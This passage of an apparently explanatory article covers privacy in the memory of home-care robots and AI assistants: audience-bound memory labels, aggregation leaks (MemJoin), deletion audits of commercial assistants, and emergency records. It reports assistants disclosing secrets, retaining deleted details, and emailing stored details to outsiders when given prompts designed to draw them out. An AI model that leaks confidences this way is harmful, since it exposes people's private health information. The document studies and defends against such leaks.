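| New dressing on his leg | Father and nurse | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Rubbish collection day | Public | Included | Included | Included |

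When the daughter asks about the week, the model receives only the lunch plans and the collection day. Because the accident is not in that text, she can't trick the model into mentioning it, and a refusal to answer can't hint at it. The wording of the reply still matters, since "nothing much happened" would be false. "I can only tell you about things we've discussed together" would be true every week and reveal nothing.

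The rule also blocks good news. If the father told the robot privately that he had walked to the shop, the robot can't tell his daughter. It also can't use the accident to choose a suitable café while she is in the conversation. And if he told his daughter and his nurse separately about a fall, the robot can't mention it when they are together, even though both know. Liu accepts these losses because deciding who else already knows something would require the guesswork that the rule avoids.

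Liu's 79 computer-generated scenarios included prying questions, contradictory evidence about who was present, and planted false memories. The system let through all of the permitted facts and none of the forbidden ones. It fell back on public information in all 16 scenarios that called for it. A version without the check let forbidden facts through every time, but Liu had built the scenarios so that it would. The test therefore confirms that the program applies its rule correctly, but doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would leak information.

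A month later, Liu (2026) reported a larger test in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, using 10,000 generated histories of conversations among several people. Without the check, 82% of the texts that the system assembled for the model contained forbidden information, while with it, none of 200,000 did. The check also raised the share of relevant permitted facts that appeared in the first five search results from 67% to 97%, because entries about other people no longer took up places. The 82% depends on how Liu generated the histories, so real households may have a much lower rate.

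The second design also covers summaries that combine information meant for different people, such as a note about both the accident and the lunch plans. The system can write two separate notes, or show the combined note only to people who were present for both. The owner can also grant access to a single entry, so the father could let his daughter hear about his walk to the shop. That permission doesn't extend to any summary the system later makes from the entry.

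Labels based on who was present can't express every rule a family might want. A daughter may need to know the time of her father's appointment but not the reason for it. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants on rules like this, which people state in ordinary language and revise over time. It covers 23 invented households, with 184 questions for each measure. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

| What the model receives | Permitted questions answered properly | Access rules broken | Failures to forget after a deletion request |
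|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% |
| Entries from an ordinary search | 51.1% | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| Entries from a search that considers the requester and the rules | 39.1% | 14.7% | 14.1% |

Taking the rules into account during the search protected people only slightly better than giving the model everything, a difference of about four questions out of 184, and it made the assistant far less useful. Much of that loss occurred because the search often missed information the model needed. The method added information about the requester and the rules to the search, whereas Liu's check excludes an entry outright. Exclusion is easier to guarantee, but someone first has to turn the family's rules into labels.

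### Secrets that no single entry contains

Suppose the father, with his daughter in the room, asks the robot to book a taxi to Elm Street for Thursday at two. On another day, again in front of her, he asks it to write "CPS" next to Thursday. A public directory lists CPS at Elm Street as a continence clinic. When the daughter asks whether her father is free on Thursday, Liu's rule allows all three entries, and the model may reply that he has an appointment at the continence clinic.

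*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemJoin, a test that measures this risk. In each of its 288 invented cases, the sessions together reveal something sensitive about a person, but no single session does. The assistant then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the secret, such as writing to a letting office about a change of payment date.

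Six memory systems each stored and retrieved the sessions differently, and the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers. It had a short instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. Yang and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the complete secret about the right person.

This happened in 5.9% of cases with LangMem, the most protective of the six systems, and in 13.9% with A-Mem, the least protective. When the model received the original conversations in full, it happened in 22.9%. The memory systems may have done better partly because they lost or failed to retrieve some of the pieces, which does not protect privacy reliably. With other models writing the answers, the six systems' rates ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%.

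Yang and colleagues then tried several remedies. These are the results for A-Mem:

| Change | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger privacy instruction | 13.9% → 13.2% | 20.2% → 20.2% |
| Masking personal details | 13.9% → 0% | 20.2% → 5.2% |
| Replacing names and codes that link entries | 13.9% → 5.6% | 20.2% → 19.2% |
| Retrieving only one entry | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 13.2% |
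| A second model checking the finished answer | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 27.8% |

The instruction barely helped here. With another system, MemGPT, it roughly halved disclosures but made the model refuse more often. Checking the finished answer worked best. The rise in completed tasks is less impressive because it came mainly from tasks that counted leaving out private details as part of success. The second model was also told what each task permitted, and a robot would need to get that information from the family.

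A home robot could use both methods. Removing memory entries that the current listener shouldn't hear would keep Tuesday's remark from the model, and checking the reply before the robot speaks might catch a mention of the clinic. Language models judged all the answers, and the study involved no real users.

### Deleting a conversation and what came from it

The father may regret his remark and ask the robot to forget it. If the robot deletes only Tuesday's conversation, the nightly summary still mentions the accident, so anything derived from a record must be deleted as well. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) makes this point about a scheduling assistant that stores someone's medical restriction, which a later session could recover from a summary.

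In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. They opened free accounts for two invented people and revealed 83 personal details about each in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything. After deleting the chats but leaving the separate saved memory in place, they could still find from 31% (Claude) to 81% (ChatGPT) of the details.

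Users could not rely on the memory page to find the rest. On average, asking about specific details uncovered 21 percentage points more of them than the assistants displayed, and Gemini and Copilot displayed none.

Finally, Jarin and colleagues deleted everything the services let them delete, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often the answers contained the correct detail. The last column also includes indirect or manipulative questions, and accounts that had received the details in pasted text with phrases such as "remember this".

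| Assistant | Direct questions after ordinary chats | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The details that survived included mental health problems. The researchers couldn't tell whether summaries had preserved these details, because they could not see inside the services. A hidden copy or a slow deletion process could have produced the same answers. Some answers may have been lucky guesses, although the researchers chose unusual details to make this less likely. For Gemini, the option to delete all saved memories was missing, so the researchers followed Google's alternative instructions.

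A robot that sends messages to relatives has another way to leak old information. In the audit, Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails by itself. When the researchers used prompts designed to draw out stored details, 31.9% of its attempts put the detail in an email to an outsider.

Keeping a link from every summary to its sources would help. In Liu's second design, the system can use a summary only while all of its sources remain valid. If the father withdraws Tuesday's remark, any summary based on it becomes unusable. This stops the model from reading the summary, but Liu's design doesn't cover erasing the copies on disk. The link also has to remain each time the system rewrites the summary. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of voice assistants, recommends keeping the speaker and session attached to an entry even after the system has merged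 or summarised it.

### Working out who is in the room

*CIMemories*, MemJoin, the commercial audit and Liu's two designs were software tests, with no robots, patients or caregivers. *GateMem* came closest, with its invented households and medical cases. Some robot systems keep people's information separate. *HARMONI* (2026) describes one that recognises speakers, stores their facial features and maintains a profile for each person. It shows what it has learned by displaying the updated profile on a screen, so a daughter standing next to her father could read his profile. *Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that can compare a voice with samples from family members, but a separate memory for each member is only planned.

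Liu's software identifies people by their email addresses, phone numbers or work accounts. If it links one of these to the wrong person, the rule gives that person someone else's private information. A robot has much weaker evidence of who is present. Sisters can sound alike, and even a robot that recognises every voice it hears may leave a silent guest or someone listening from the hallway off its list.

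When a robot records who was present for a remark, the dangerous mistake is to include someone who wasn't there. If it hears the daughter's voice in an old family video and lists her as present, it could later share the father's next remark with her. When the robot answers a question, the danger is overlooking someone who can hear the answer. A cautious robot would therefore leave anyone it is unsure about off the label when it records, but assume they are present when it speaks.

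When Liu's system can't identify who is present, it uses only public information and stores nothing new. With a television on all afternoon, a robot might often be unable to identify people, and then it couldn't use the father's own medicine schedule to remind him. In Liu's second study, every cautious way of handling uncertain identities prevented leaks but also withheld some information that people were entitled to.

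Giving the robot an owner who can see everything causes a different problem. If the father is the owner, he can ask about anything his daughter tells the robot in confidence, perhaps that she is exhausted from looking after him. If she bought the robot and registered as its owner, she can ask about Tuesday. A household robot may need to have no such owner, or at least to have the care recipient in that role.

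Cameras make the labels harder to apply because they record things that nobody chose to tell the robot. The robot in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* is never told that its resident is ill, and only sees that a laptop usually kept in a backpack now lies open on the bedroom desk. The father's robot might see wet sheets in the washing machine at three in the morning. If his daughter walks past while the camera is recording, the rule counts her as part of the audience, even if she notices nothing. A safer default would be to let only the father access what the robot has seen but not been told, until he decides otherwise.

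### Emergencies

Suppose the father collapses on Saturday, and the ambulance crew ask the robot what medicines he takes. He discussed a new blood thinner with his nurse on Thursday while the robot was listening. The daughter wasn't there for that conversation and the crew are strangers, so Liu's rule withholds the entry from both her and the crew. The permissions in the second design don't solve this, because they can be granted only to people the system can already identify.

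The household could instead prepare a short emergency record listing his medicines, allergies and doctor. The robot would release it if he fell and didn't respond, or if someone pressed an emergency button, and would tell him afterwards who received it. A fixed rule should control the release, so that nobody can get the record by manipulating the language model. His daughter could still press the button out of curiosity, but she would see only what he had agreed to include, and he could leave out his incontinence.

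His incontinence may also matter to his health, since new incontinence can be a symptom of something treatable. The robot could ask him in private whether he would like the nurse to know, but the health concern isn't a reason to tell his daughter.
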